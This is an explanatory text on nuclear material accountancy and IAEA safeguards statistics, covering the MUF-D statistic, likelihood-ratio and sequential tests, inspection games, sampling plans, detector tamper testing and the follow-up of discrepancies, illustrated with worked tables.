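MUF-D also works for the understated beginning inventory described earlier, where the books showed only 900 of 1,000 units and MUF was zero. D is 900 − 1,000 = −100, so MUF-D is again 100, if inspectors measured the beginning inventory while the 100 unrecorded units were still there.

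Like the other checks, MUF-D covers only material that was available for verification. According to the manual, material removed before it could be verified is clearly not safeguarded. But if the operator secretly ships 100 units to an undeclared plant after the inspectors have verified them, the declared shipments still match what the inspectors saw leave, and the loss appears in MUF.

### Why subtracting D removes much of the error

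MUF-D is not necessarily less certain than MUF or D, although subtracting one uncertain figure from another normally gives a less certain result. MUF and D both contain the operator's measurement errors, so the subtraction can cancel some of them.

Take a stratum of N items, of which inspectors measure n. The error model for D needs one addition, a systematic error C that both parties share, for example because they use the same faulty sampling procedure:

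Oⱼ = μⱼ + C + S_O + R_Oj

Iⱼ = μⱼ + C + S_I + R_Ij

The operator measures every item, so the stratum adds an error of N(C + S_O), plus the sum of N random errors, to MUF. The shared error C cancels out of D, which contains N(S_O − S_I) plus the random errors from the sample, scaled up to the whole stratum. If the errors are independent, the variances are

V(MUF) = N²(σ_C² + σ_SO²) + Nσ_RO²

V(D) = N²(σ_SO² + σ_SI²) + N²(σ_RO² + σ_RI²)/n

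When inspectors subtract D from MUF, the operator's own systematic error, N × S_O, disappears. The shared error and the inspectors' systematic error remain. The random errors need more care, because the sampled items appear in both statistics and the others appear only in MUF. Collecting the terms gives

V(MUF-D) = N²(σ_C² + σ_SI²) + Nσ_RI² + (N²/n − N)(σ_RO² + σ_RI²)

The manual proves that this is the same as

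V(MUF-D) = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V₀

where V₀ is the part of MUF's variance that comes from shared systematic errors, here N²σ_C². Subtracting V(MUF) from V(D) removes the operator's systematic error, but it also subtracts the shared error, which V(D) never contained. Adding V₀ once corrects for this. Adding it a second time includes the shared error in MUF-D, where it belongs. The formula also holds for several strata.

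Correcting MUF by D removes the operator's systematic error but not all of the random error. Suppose an operator's measurements of 300 drums have a systematic error of 0.2 kg and a random error of 0.2 kg per drum. The systematic error contributes 60 kg to the standard deviation of MUF, and the random error only 3.5 kg. If inspectors measure ten drums, the 60 kg disappears from MUF-D, but the operator's random error now contributes 19 kg because the ten drums have to represent all 300. The operator's total contribution still falls by more than two-thirds. MUF-D also includes the inspectors' errors, so it can be either more or less certain than MUF.

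The manual's two plants show both outcomes.

| Standard deviation | Low-enriched uranium plant (kg uranium) | Mixed oxide plant (kg plutonium) |
|---|---|---|
| MUF | 212 | 3.3 |
| D | 293 | 5.2 |
| MUF-D | 202 | 4.6 |

At the uranium plant, MUF-D is slightly more precise than the operator's MUF. At the plutonium plant, the inspectors' measurements add more error than subtracting D removes, so the standard deviation of MUF-D is 40% larger than that of MUF. A shared systematic error of about 1.5 kg remains in the plutonium plant's result.

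Inspectors test only for a large positive MUF-D, because a loss would produce one. With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.645 standard deviations, or 333 kg of uranium at the first plant and 7.5 kg of plutonium at the second. The goal amounts are 1,500 kg and 8 kg, respectively.

### The chance of detecting a loss

The manual calculates the chance of detecting 900 kg of missing uranium at a 5% false alarm rate. It uses planning figures for the uranium plant, which give MUF-D a standard deviation of about 305 kg instead of 202 kg. The alarm level is therefore about 500 kg.

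| Hidden by small falsifications | Diverted into MUF | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 500 kg | 0.841 |
| 100 kg | 800 kg | 0.886 |

The expected value of MUF-D is 900 kg in both cases, but a larger falsification makes D, and therefore MUF-D, more variable. Here the manual multiplies the random variance of D by a factor that grows with the amount falsified, up to its usual limit of 4. With 400 kg falsified, the standard deviation of MUF-D rises to about 400 kg, so the expected value is one standard deviation above the alarm level and the detection probability is 84%.

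According to the manual, this allowance is only an assumed relationship, chosen for simplicity. Picard (1988), in *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, examined the problem more generally. The variance of MUF-D has three parts. The first two, which correspond to the terms in the formula above, are the variance that the inspectors' balance would have if they measured everything and the extra uncertainty from measuring only a sample. The third part appears only when records are false, and depends on how the false entries and the sample happen to overlap. Picard warned that falsification can also make the distribution of MUF-D far from normal. Inspectors who assume a normal distribution and ignore the third part may greatly overestimate their chance of detecting a theft.

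The plutonium plant gives much worse results. In the manual's example, 6.5 kg goes missing. Small falsifications hide 5 kg of it, and the other 1.5 kg appears in MUF. The false alarm rate is 2.5%, so the alarm level is 1.96 standard deviations, or 9.0 kg, which is more than the amount missing. The test detects the loss with a probability of only 0.307.

Even the loss of a full significant quantity (8 kg) would probably go undetected at this plant. If all of it appears in MUF, the test detects it 41% of the time with a 2.5% false alarm rate, and 28% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate.

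### Two ordinary results that add up to an alarm

Inspectors could instead test D first and then, if they find no significant difference, accept the operator's MUF and test that. The manual recommends MUF-D over this pair of tests, and some invented results for its plutonium plant help explain why. MUF is 4.2 kg and D is −3.6 kg. With a 5% false alarm rate for each test, a MUF above 5.4 kg or a D below −8.6 kg would raise an alarm, so neither result would raise one. But MUF-D is 7.8 kg, which is above its alarm level of 7.5 kg.

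The manual also recommends giving a range for the true loss. The 95% confidence interval from MUF alone runs from −2.2 to 10.6 kg, which includes both zero and the goal amount. The 90% interval from MUF-D runs from 0.3 to 15.4 kg. Inspectors can conclude that some plutonium is probably missing, but they cannot tell whether the amount is trivial or nearly two significant quantities.

The same method can be much more informative at the uranium plant. In the manual's example for that plant, MUF-D is 32.6 kg of uranium-235, with a 95% interval from 21.2 to 44.0 kg. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is statistically significant, but the whole interval is well below the goal amount of 75 kg.

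To compare the two approaches fairly, inspectors have to give them the same overall false alarm rate. In setting that rate, they can't treat D and MUF as independent, because both contain the operator's errors. At the uranium plant, the correlation is 0.72. The manual warns that ignoring the correlation can lead to completely wrong conclusions. It uses a graph by Avenhaus and Beedgen to divide the overall false alarm rate between the two tests. For the plutonium plant, with an overall target of 2.5%, the graph gives about 1.8% for D and 0.9% for MUF.

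The manual's figures give these chances of detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium:

| How the operator takes the plutonium | MUF-D test | Separate D and MUF tests |
|---|---|---|
| All into MUF | 41% | 55% |
| Half into MUF, half hidden by small falsifications | 42% | 23% |
| All hidden by small falsifications | 42% | 31% |

The separate tests do better than the MUF-D test when the operator hasn't falsified the records, because the operator's MUF is more precise than MUF-D. They do much worse when the operator splits the loss between missing material and false records, since each test then has only 4 kg to detect. The MUF-D test performs almost the same in every case. The comparison slightly favours the separate tests, because the manual's levels give them an actual false alarm rate of 2.7% instead of 2.5%.

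Inspectors don't know which method an operator might use to divert material, so the manual compares the lowest detection probability for each testing approach. For the plutonium plant, that probability is 41% with MUF-D and at most 23% with separate tests. MUF-D's advantage is smaller at the uranium plant. When inspectors also check individual items there, the lowest probability of detecting a 1,500 kg diversion is 93% with MUF-D and at most 90% with separate tests.

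The manual also cites a general proof that MUF-D has the higher detection probability. Its own figures for unfalsified records at the plutonium plant show that this cannot be true of every possible theft. The claim makes sense if it refers to the lowest detection probability across all possible thefts, which is the measure the manual uses to choose between the tests.

### The likelihood-ratio test

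MUF-D discards much of the information in the operator's measurements, even though they are often more precise than the inspectors'. *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) studies a test that uses both sets of measurements.

In their model, d is the amount diverted and f is the amount hidden by falsification. The two balances are

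operator's MUF = d − f + operator's error

inspectors' MUF = d + inspectors' error

The inspectors' MUF here is the same as MUF-D. The likelihood-ratio test measures how well the two balances fit the assumption that d and f are both zero, then finds the non-negative values of d and f that fit the balances best. It signals an alarm if the second fit is better than the first by more than a set amount.

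In one of Goldman and Beedgen's examples, each balance has a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator's MUF is 1 kg and the inspectors' is 3 kg. If nothing is wrong, these are one and three standard deviations from their expected values, so the misfit is 1² + 3² = 10. A diversion of 3 kg, with 2 kg of it hidden by false records, would reduce the misfit to zero. This reduction of 10 is well above the limit of 4.4 for a 5% false alarm rate, so the test raises an alarm. The paired test of D and MUF does not, because a MUF of 1 kg and a D of −2 kg are both within its limits.

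The paired test can also signal an alarm when the likelihood-ratio test does not. Suppose the operator's balance shows a loss of 3 kg and the inspectors' shows a gain of 3 kg. MUF is large enough to trigger the paired test, but no combination of diversion and falsification fits these figures better than the absence of both, so the likelihood-ratio test gives no alarm. Goldman and Beedgen considered this result less worrying than the reverse, but still possibly a concern.

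They calculated detection probabilities for different values of d and f. The table gives their results for a 3 kg loss when the operator's standard deviation is 1 kg and the false alarm rate is 5%. It also gives the detection probability for a test of MUF-D alone, calculated from the same model.

| Amount falsified | Inspectors' error | Paired test | Likelihood ratio | MUF-D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
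| 0 kg | 1 kg | 85% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 kg | 1 kg | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| 2 kg | 1 kg | 38% | 88% | 91% |
| 3 kg | 1 kg | 62% | 85% | 91% |
| 0 kg | 4 kg | 74% | 83% | 19% |
| 1 kg | 4 kg | 39% | 53% | 19% |
| 2 kg | 4 kg | 18% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 kg | 4 kg | 16% | 13% | 19% |

The likelihood-ratio test does better than the paired test whenever the operator falsifies less than the full amount taken. Its advantage is largest when the inspectors measure as precisely as the operator. If the inspectors' error is four times the operator's and the operator falsifies the full amount, the paired test is slightly better.

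MUF-D alone still gives the best protection against an operator who hides the whole loss with false records. But when the operator has not falsified the records and the inspectors' measurements are imprecise, it detects the loss only 19% of the time, compared with 83% for the likelihood-ratio test, because it corrects a precise MUF with an imprecise D.

These results assume that the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, and that inspectors know the error variances, which in practice they can only estimate. The model also leaves out the extra variability that falsification causes when inspectors measure only a sample, which Picard warned about.

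### From one balance to a sequence

If a plant closes its balance only once a year, a theft may go unnoticed for many months. Near-real-time accountancy shortens this delay by closing the balance more often, such as every two months or even every few days. Less material passes through the plant in each period, so the balance is usually more precise and a sudden large loss is easier to see. But if a thief takes a little in every period, each balance may look normal.

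Dividing the year also has a statistical disadvantage. According to the manual, a single test over the whole period and the whole plant has an advantage over separate tests of its parts, for much the same reason that MUF-D has an advantage over separate tests of MUF and D. Inspectors who want early warning of a sudden loss and good detection of a slow one therefore need to test each new balance together with the earlier ones.

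False records complicate this because each ending inventory is also the next period's beginning inventory. In the example with fully false books, the operator recorded 700 units at the end of the first period when only 600 were there. Suppose nothing more goes missing in the second period, and receipts equal shipments. The operator then has two choices.

| Second period | Operator repeats the false figure | Operator corrects the record |
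|---|---|---|
| Recorded beginning inventory | 700 | 700 |
| Recorded ending inventory | 700 | 600 |
| MUF | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 |
| MUF-D | 0 | 0 |

MUF-D for the second period is zero whether the operator repeats the false figure or corrects the record. That is correct, since the theft happened in the first period, but inspectors who missed it then have a second chance to find it. If the operator repeats the false figure, they can measure the ending inventory and find the shortage. If the operator corrects the record, the old loss appears in MUF. A test of MUF-D for the second period alone would miss either sign of the theft, because the subtraction cancels it out.

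Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, took account of these links between periods. Earlier work had shown that MUF-D is the best statistic for a single period, under suitable assumptions. Avenhaus and Leitner found that, for a sequence of periods, the test with the highest overall detection probability uses a different weighted combination of MUF and D.

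### Looking for a trend

In most sequential tests, analysts first subtract the part of each balance that they could have predicted from earlier ones. For instance, an error in one ending inventory that makes MUF too high will tend to make the next MUF too low. Analysts then divide the remainder by its standard deviation. For the operator's balances, the result is called SITMUF, short for standardised independent transformed MUF. If nothing is missing, its values should vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one.

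Page's test then looks for a run of values that are slightly too high. It keeps a running total, adding each new value minus a small allowance and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the alarm level is 3, and six balances give these invented values:

| Balance | Standardised value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
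| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

None of the six values would be significant alone at the 5% level, but the total crosses the alarm level at the sixth balance. If analysts knew how a thief would spread the loss, they could design a more powerful test for that pattern. Since they don't, they use tests such as Page's that work reasonably well against many patterns.

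Software now does these calculations. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for the program MAPIT, users set an alarm level from a chosen false alarm probability, estimate the chance of detecting a loss, and apply Page's test to SITMUF values. They also vary the measurement uncertainties to see how the results change. The tutorial suggests testing whether improving only the most influential measurements works nearly as well as improving all of them.

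The tests require a covariance matrix, a table showing how uncertain each balance is and how strongly the errors in different balances are related. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call this matrix the key quantity that determines the chance of detecting a loss. Their method updates the matrix as a plant collects more data. Bonner and colleagues simulated how mistakes in the estimated measurement errors affect the calculated detection probabilities for a sequence of balances.

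### Slow falsification at a mixed oxide plant

In the late 1980s, a group at Los Alamos studied how these methods would work at a modern plant making mixed oxide fuel. Picard and Pillay (1989), in *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, developed the theory for sequences of MUF-D and applied it to falsification spread over many balance periods. They concluded that many of the methods for sequences of MUF also work for MUF-D, once analysts calculate how its values in different periods are related. Inspectors use the same measurements for one period's ending inventory and the next period's beginning inventory, so consecutive balances need a different formula from balances further apart.

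Pillay, Picard and Hafer (1989), in *Materials Accounting and International Safeguards for MOX Facilities*, give figures for such a plant, based on an automated production line at Hanford in the United States. It would process about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and close its balance every two months. The limit of error for one MUF was about 2.1 kg, but the standard deviation of MUF-D was more than five times that of MUF. They called the ability of sequential tests to detect falsification "comparatively poor" when MUF-D is this uncertain.

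Limits of error are conventionally two standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 1.05 kg for MUF and at least 5.25 kg for MUF-D. The table gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect, based on these values, a 5% false alarm rate, and a loss of 8 kg. For the loss spread over a year, the test is applied to the sum of six balances, and their errors are treated as independent.

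| How the plutonium goes missing | Honest books, test of MUF | False books, test of MUF-D |
|---|---|---|
| All in one two-month period | Almost 100% | About 45% |
| Evenly over six periods | About 93% | About 15% |

Real balances are not independent. Recurring systematic errors would make the yearly total less certain, while errors in the inventories taken between periods would partly cancel. The calculation also ignores the effect of false records on the variance. Still, it shows that good accounts can protect well against slow theft when the operator's records are honest, but poorly when the operator falsifies them.

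Pillay and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the inspectors' less precise instruments and limited samples. Another cause is material that stays in storage for the whole period. It adds no error to MUF, because the operator lists it at the same value at the beginning and the end. Inspectors still have to check that nobody has removed any of it, and their measurement errors add to MUF-D.

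At this plant, small changes to the best plan's sample sizes, and so to how inspectors divided their effort, made little difference to precision.

The plant's design also creates problems that statistics alone cannot solve. The operator measures individual fuel pins but not the finished assemblies, so an insider could replace pins after the last measurement. Plutonium-241 also decays fast enough to matter when large stocks are stored for months. If the operator does not write off the decayed material carefully, the accounts will show a small loss in every period, which looks like slow theft. Inspectors cannot measure material that has decayed, so they have to accept or recalculate the operator's figure.

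*International safeguards for an automated MOX (mixed-oxide) fuel fabrication facility* (Pillay, Stirpe and Picard, 1988), an earlier study of the same kind of plant, concluded that the IAEA could meet many of its goals there, including timely detection of both sudden and slow losses. But it found that limited inspection resources and the difficulty of measuring plutonium in large fuel assemblies would reduce the chance of detecting several kinds of falsification. Pillay and colleagues later recommended setting verification goals that inspectors could achieve and designing the accounting system together with the plant, so that operators could track material through every blending and splitting step.

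## Planning against an operator who knows the method

The IAEA has published its sampling formulas, so a dishonest operator can work out which theft inspectors using them are least likely to detect. Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines such a game as a model of an inspectorate with limited resources that checks whether an operator keeps to agreed rules, when the operator may want to break them and would do so strategically. Quality control is different because nobody chooses where faults occur in a production run. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), serious work on inspection games began in the early 1960s with studies for the US arms control agency.

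In the sampling version, the operator chooses how many items to falsify in each stratum and how much to take from each. The inspectors choose how many items to check, within a budget. For any set of sample sizes, some theft is most likely to escape detection, and the minimax solution is the set of sizes that makes this highest chance of escape as low as possible. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) calls the resulting detection probability "guaranteed", because nothing the operator can do in the model lowers it.

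### A game with two strata

Suppose stratum A has 100 cans with 4 kg of plutonium each, and stratum B has 100 cans with 2 kg each. A thief wants 8 kg and can get it by emptying two cans from A, four from B, or one from A and two from B. The inspectors can make 56 checks, and they always detect an emptied can if they check it. The table shows the thief's chance of escaping.

| Checks in A and B | Two cans from A | Four cans from B | One from A, two from B | Thief's best chance |
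|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 0 | 19% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 28 and 28 | 52% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| 36 and 20 | 41% | 40% | 41% | 41% |

With 36 checks in stratum A and 20 in stratum B, the thief has nearly the same chance of going undetected whatever the thief does. Moving one check from one stratum to the other raises the thief's best chance to 42%. The thief gains nothing from knowing these sample sizes, as long as the choice of individual cans stays secret.

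The example leaves out partial thefts. The IAEA's 1982 manual handles them by planning separately for large and medium-sized defects. A fuller game would let the thief choose any size of defect, but the manual reports that limited calculations with such a game gave basically the same inspection plans.

### Why the game nearly reproduces the ordinary formula

For the low-enriched uranium plant, the manual compares the minimax solution with its ordinary sample size formula. The game solution gives each check a chance of M/T of exposing the thief, where M is the goal amount and T is all the uranium in the plant. Here that is 1,500/502,400, or about 0.3%. The total number of checks, n, follows from

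(1 − M/T)^n = beta

With beta at 0.05, the total number of checks, n, is about 1,002. The solution divides them among the strata in proportion to the uranium each holds. The main stratum has 240,000 kg, or 48% of the total, so it gets 479 checks, compared with 470 under the ordinary formula.

The two results are close because each item holds only a small part of the goal amount, M. If each item contains an amount x, inspectors using the ordinary formula check a fraction 1 − beta^(x/M) of the stratum. Under the game solution, they check a fraction of about y = −(x/M) ln(beta). The first fraction equals 1 − e^(−y), which is almost equal to y when y is small. In the main stratum, y is 0.040 and 1 − e^(−y) is 0.039. The results differ more when a few items make up the goal amount. In the two-stratum game, dividing the checks in proportion to the plutonium would put 37 in A and 19 in B, one check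 away from the best plan.

The manual also covers strata where checks cost different amounts. Once M and beta are fixed, these costs barely change the sample sizes. A smaller budget should therefore raise beta in every stratum, not only where checks are expensive.

### One detection probability for several tests

A thief can also split the theft among methods that different tests are meant to detect, so the manual calculates the chance that every test misses. If the thief takes a fraction a of the goal amount through large and medium-sized defects, the item checks miss them with probability beta^a. The MUF-D test has to detect the rest, which the thief hides through small falsifications or lets appear in MUF. The manual treats the item checks and the MUF-D test as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities of missing.

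The table shows some of its results for 1,500 kg of missing uranium, with beta and the false alarm probability both at 5%.

| Taken through large and medium defects | Taken in other ways | Item checks miss | MUF-D misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 1,500 kg | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 450 kg | 1,050 kg | 41% | 13% | 5.4% |
| 1,050 kg | 450 kg | 12% | 57% | 7.0% |
| 1,500 kg | 0 kg | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |

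The third row is the thief's best choice, so the overall detection probability is 93%. This is slightly below the 95% the inspectors planned for in the item checks, because this thief leaves only 450 kg for the MUF-D test to detect.

If inspectors test D and MUF separately, they can't just multiply the probabilities that the item checks, D and MUF each miss the theft, because D and MUF are correlated. In the worst split the manual tried, the thief takes 375 kg through large and medium defects, hides 750 kg through small falsifications and lets 375 kg appear in MUF. The item checks miss the theft with probability 47%, and D and MUF both miss it with probability 20%, so the thief escapes 9.5% of the time. Treating D and MUF as independent would give 12.6%, which is too high because an operator's measurement error that hides a loss in one test tends to reveal it in the other. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic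 had found that inspectors could neglect this correlation in an example based on a reprocessing plant in New York State, but the manual's uranium plant shows that this isn't always safe.

The overall chance of detection can also show where extra checks add little. At the manual's mixed oxide plant, measurement error is so large that the thief does best by letting the whole 8 kg plutonium loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), which escapes detection 59% of the time. The manual sets beta, the accepted chance of missing the theft, at 0.20 for the item checks, but raising it to about a third would leave the thief's best chance practically unchanged. The higher beta would cut the sample in the store of 360 plutonium items from 26 to 18.

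### What the calculation takes for granted

All these probabilities hold only if the operator cannot predict which items will be drawn, cannot move or replace items between listing and measurement, and cannot influence the inspectors' instruments and samples. In a textbook example from *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a thief has emptied four of a store's 40 cans, each of which held about 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors who check 18 cans have a 92% chance of finding an empty one. The table shows how that chance changes when one of the conditions fails. The 50% failure rates are invented for illustration.

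| Situation | Detection with 18 checks | Detection with all 40 cans checked |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 92% | 100% |
| The operator knows the draw in advance | 0% | 100% |
| The operator has a 50% chance of swapping each selected empty can for a full one | 64% | 94% |
| There is a 50% chance that the detector has been rigged to confirm every record | 46% | 50% |

Inspectors can largely make up for occasional swaps by doing more checks, since the operator has to succeed every time. More checks barely help against a rigged detector, because it gives a wrong reading for every can.

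Keeping the selected numbers secret protects the sample at a stocktaking, but it doesn't help with material that arrives and leaves between scheduled visits. For uranium enrichment and fuel plants, the IAEA developed a system that Rosenthal and colleagues call "mailbox declarations". At an enrichment plant, the operator records each cylinder's weight, enrichment and identification number, usually in an IAEA computer on the site, and then keeps the cylinder for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random times and measure whatever cylinders are there. The operator must not be able to change the entries, for the same reason that the item list at a stocktaking must be fixed.

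Suppose the operator has to keep each cylinder for ten days, and inspectors come on 12 randomly chosen occasions a year. A falsified cylinder has a 28% chance of being there during a visit. If the operator falsifies four cylinders at different times, there is a 75% chance that at least one will be there during a visit. If the operator knows the dates, it can ship all four between visits, so the chance falls to zero.

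Inspectors find it hard to surprise operators in some countries. Border officials know when an inspector enters, airlines pass on passenger lists, and some plants are far from an airport. Staff at the gate can also delay an inspector while others clear away evidence. Surprise is easier in Canada and Japan, where the IAEA has field offices, and in much of Europe, where inspectors travel freely.

Avenhaus describes the same weakness in ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In his model, a passenger gains nothing on average by travelling without a ticket if the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. The model also predicts that fines will pay for the inspectors. The chance of a check in Munich roughly matched that ratio, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual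 fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began.

Seals and cameras guard against swaps and against removals after a measurement. A seal should show that someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. A thief might still fit a counterfeit seal, or cut through the container wall and repair it. Someone could hide activity from a camera by placing a picture of the normal scene in front of the lens, so inspectors may use two cameras with different focal lengths. The IAEA sometimes remeasures items even when the seal looks intact, in case someone has defeated it without leaving a trace.

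A thief can also leave the can in place and replace its contents. Two kilograms of some other material will satisfy an inspector who only weighs the can, but a neutron detector will show that there is no plutonium inside.

**Control of samples.** When inspectors need powder for laboratory analysis, plant staff do much of the handling. If the staff fill the sample bottle from a can other than the one the inspectors chose, the laboratory will measure the wrong material very precisely. Inspectors therefore need to watch the sampling and keep the bottle under their control until it leaves for the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna or one of its partner laboratories.

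### Checking the detectors for tampering

Between visits, inspectors often leave equipment in locked cabinets at the plant, where the operator may have time to alter it. Checking the software code may not be enough, because an attacker can change a shared library, the firmware or the electronics instead.

In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose testing the instrument as a whole. Before handing over a detector, the inspector measures a test source at many randomly chosen settings and keeps the sequence secret. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two sets of radiation spectra. Differences larger than random noise suggest tampering.

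The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector with 100 settings and 30 seconds per measurement. In one attack, hidden code duplicated 10% of the counts, but only between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection, so that an object missing a tenth of its material would look almost complete. The test also varied the computer's clock, which triggered the code, and 38 of the 100 comparisons crossed the alarm level. None did so without tampering. A second attack adjusted the number of counts towards an expected total, and 70 comparisons crossed the alarm level. In that experiment, one comparison on the untampered detector gave a false alarm, possibly because the detector had just started up.

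The method needs a record from before the operator had access to the detector, which doesn't exist for equipment already in the field. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) therefore compared each suspect detector with a different detector, which stood in for a trusted "golden copy" that never leaves the inspectors' laboratory. They used three detectors from two manufacturers, at least one dating from 1985 or earlier. Normal differences between detectors were large, but the tampered measurements still stood out when they plotted the results against one of the settings.

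This evidence is weaker than the earlier study's. Li and colleagues identified the tampering by eye, without a fixed alarm level, and their attack duplicated half the counts instead of a tenth. A smaller change would probably be harder to distinguish from the normal differences. Both studies also tested with a caesium source. Vavrek and colleagues point out that code designed to act only when it detects uranium or plutonium would stay dormant in such a test, so inspectors might need to bring samples of those materials. The tests can make a rigged detector less likely, but nobody yet has a figure for that likelihood for use in the formulas.

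### Do states behave like players in a game?

According to Avenhaus, officials and political scientists have often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that analysts cannot show that inspections make compliance the state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

A minimax plan's guarantee holds even if the state doesn't calculate the ideal split between emptied drums and MUF, but diverts material in a hurry or in whatever way a few trusted officials can manage. If the plan detects the best-designed theft 93% of the time, it will detect a clumsier theft of the same amount at least as often, so the inspectors don't need to guess the state's motives or competence. However, another plan might do better against the thefts that states actually attempt, as the manual acknowledges when it compares combinations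 of tests. The guarantee also covers only declared material, so it doesn't apply if the state works at an undeclared site.

Motives do matter when the IAEA decides how high the detection probability should be. In Avenhaus's simplest model, a state gains d if it cheats successfully and loses b if it is caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

beta < 1/(1 + d/b)

A 90% chance of detection deters a state only if success is worth less than nine times what it would lose by being caught. At 50%, success has to be worth less than the loss, and at 20%, less than a quarter of it. No statistical method can determine how much a state values success or what it would lose by being caught. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA combined political judgment with technical factors to set detection probabilities of 90–95% for sensitive nuclear material and lower ones for other material.

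False alarms harm both sides even when the state is honest, so inspectors who were sure that a state was complying would have a reason to stop checking. The state would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that inspectors can avoid this problem by publicly committing to always check, with an alarm level sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable. The state's best response is then to comply, so in this model the inspectors benefit when the operator knows the method.

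## What to do when a measurement disagrees with the record

The IAEA uses two terms for problems that inspectors have to follow up. A discrepancy is a mismatch between the operator's records, the state's reports and what inspectors see or measure. An anomaly is an unusual condition that could indicate diversion, or that stops inspectors from ruling it out. A failed camera can be an anomaly even if every record is correct. A discrepancy can also become an anomaly if it is large or nobody can explain it. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, inspectors readily resolve almost all of these problems.

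### From a second look to a formal explanation

Suppose a drum at the illustrative fuel plant is listed at 87.5 kg of uranium, but a portable detector gives 70 kg. A sensible follow-up starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Inspectors look for their own mistakes, such as measuring the wrong drum or using an old calibration. They then compare the record with the weighing slip and laboratory sheet.
2. They measure the drum again, preferably with a different detector to avoid repeating a systematic error.
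3. If the gap remains, they weigh the drum and send powder to a laboratory. The result may take time, so they seal the drum.
4. They check more drums from the same stratum.
5. They ask the operator, and then the state, for an explanation.
6. The state corrects the record, or the IAEA leaves the discrepancy open.

If the state's explanation is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, and an unresolved dispute can go to its Board of Governors. In 2000, the IAEA's criteria also set time limits for resolving anomalies, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting*, a 2017 conference paper from FDD, a Washington research institute. If a case ran more than 30% over the limit, the IAEA counted its timely detection goal at that facility as missed. A missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. The IAEA confirms the result, reviews the reasons and asks the state to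 correct the problem.

### What two defects suggest about the other items

Correcting the records of the defective items isn't enough, because the sample represents many items that nobody has checked. The IAEA's 1982 manual describes checking the whole stratum and correcting every false record as generally impossible. Inspectors could also give the operator time to improve the records before another inspection. According to the manual, they will most often estimate how much the defects affect the balance.

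In one example, inspectors check 48 of the 360 items in the plutonium store and find two defects. At that rate, the whole store would have 15 defects, but the true number could be much higher. To find an upper limit, inspectors calculate how likely they would be to find two or fewer defects if the store held more than 15.

| False items in the store | Chance that 48 checks find two or fewer |
|---|---|
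| 15 | 68% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 43 | 5.1% |
| 44 | 4.5% |

The 95% upper limit is 43, the largest number of false items that would still give this result at least 5% of the time. The manual's approximation gives 44, including the two already found. At 0.375 kg of plutonium each, 44 empty items would be a loss of 16.5 kg, or about two significant quantities. If the false items were only half empty, the loss would be about 8 kg. With no defects in the sample, the manual's limit would have been 21 items, or 7.9 kg.

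Inspectors can use the usual sample size formula to plan a follow-up sample. The two empty items account for 0.75 kg, so a thief who took 8 kg must have emptied at least 20 of the remaining 312. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those, inspectors need to check 312 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) more items, which rounds up to 44. If they find no more defects, they can be 95% confident that less than 8 kg is missing from emptied items. A third defect would mean that a larger loss is still possible and would strengthen the case for checking the whole store.

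The follow-up sample has to be random, and the operator must not have had a chance to refill the items. Inspectors may also want to check items that were weighed on the same scale or handled during the same work shift as the defective ones. That can help them find the cause, but the formula does not apply to items chosen this way.

### Converting mistakes into kilograms

The manual also shows how to estimate the effect of many small mistakes. In its example of a low-enriched uranium plant, inspectors find 16 wrong entries in four of the seven strata.

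| Stratum | Items | Checked | Mistakes found | Midpoint of the mistakes (kg) | Estimated effect on MUF (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 470 | 9 | −0.420 | −93 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 470 | 5 | +0.201 | −101 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 15 | 1 | −0.228 | −27 |
| 7 | 800 | 8 | 1 | −0.090 | +9 |
| **Total** | | | **16** | | **−212** |

The midpoint is halfway between the largest and smallest differences, where each difference is the operator's figure minus the inspector's. In stratum 1, the 11,530 unchecked items should contain about 221 more mistakes, which together would lower MUF by 93 kg. The sign changes for strata 2 and 7 because overstating shipments or ending inventory lowers MUF.

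The estimated effect is −212 kg, plus or minus 368 kg (two standard deviations), so the true effect could lie between −580 and +156 kg. A negative value would help a thief by hiding a loss. But the range includes zero, and even a 580 kg effect would be far smaller than the 1,500 kg goal amount. The manual therefore concludes that the mistakes do not have a large effect.

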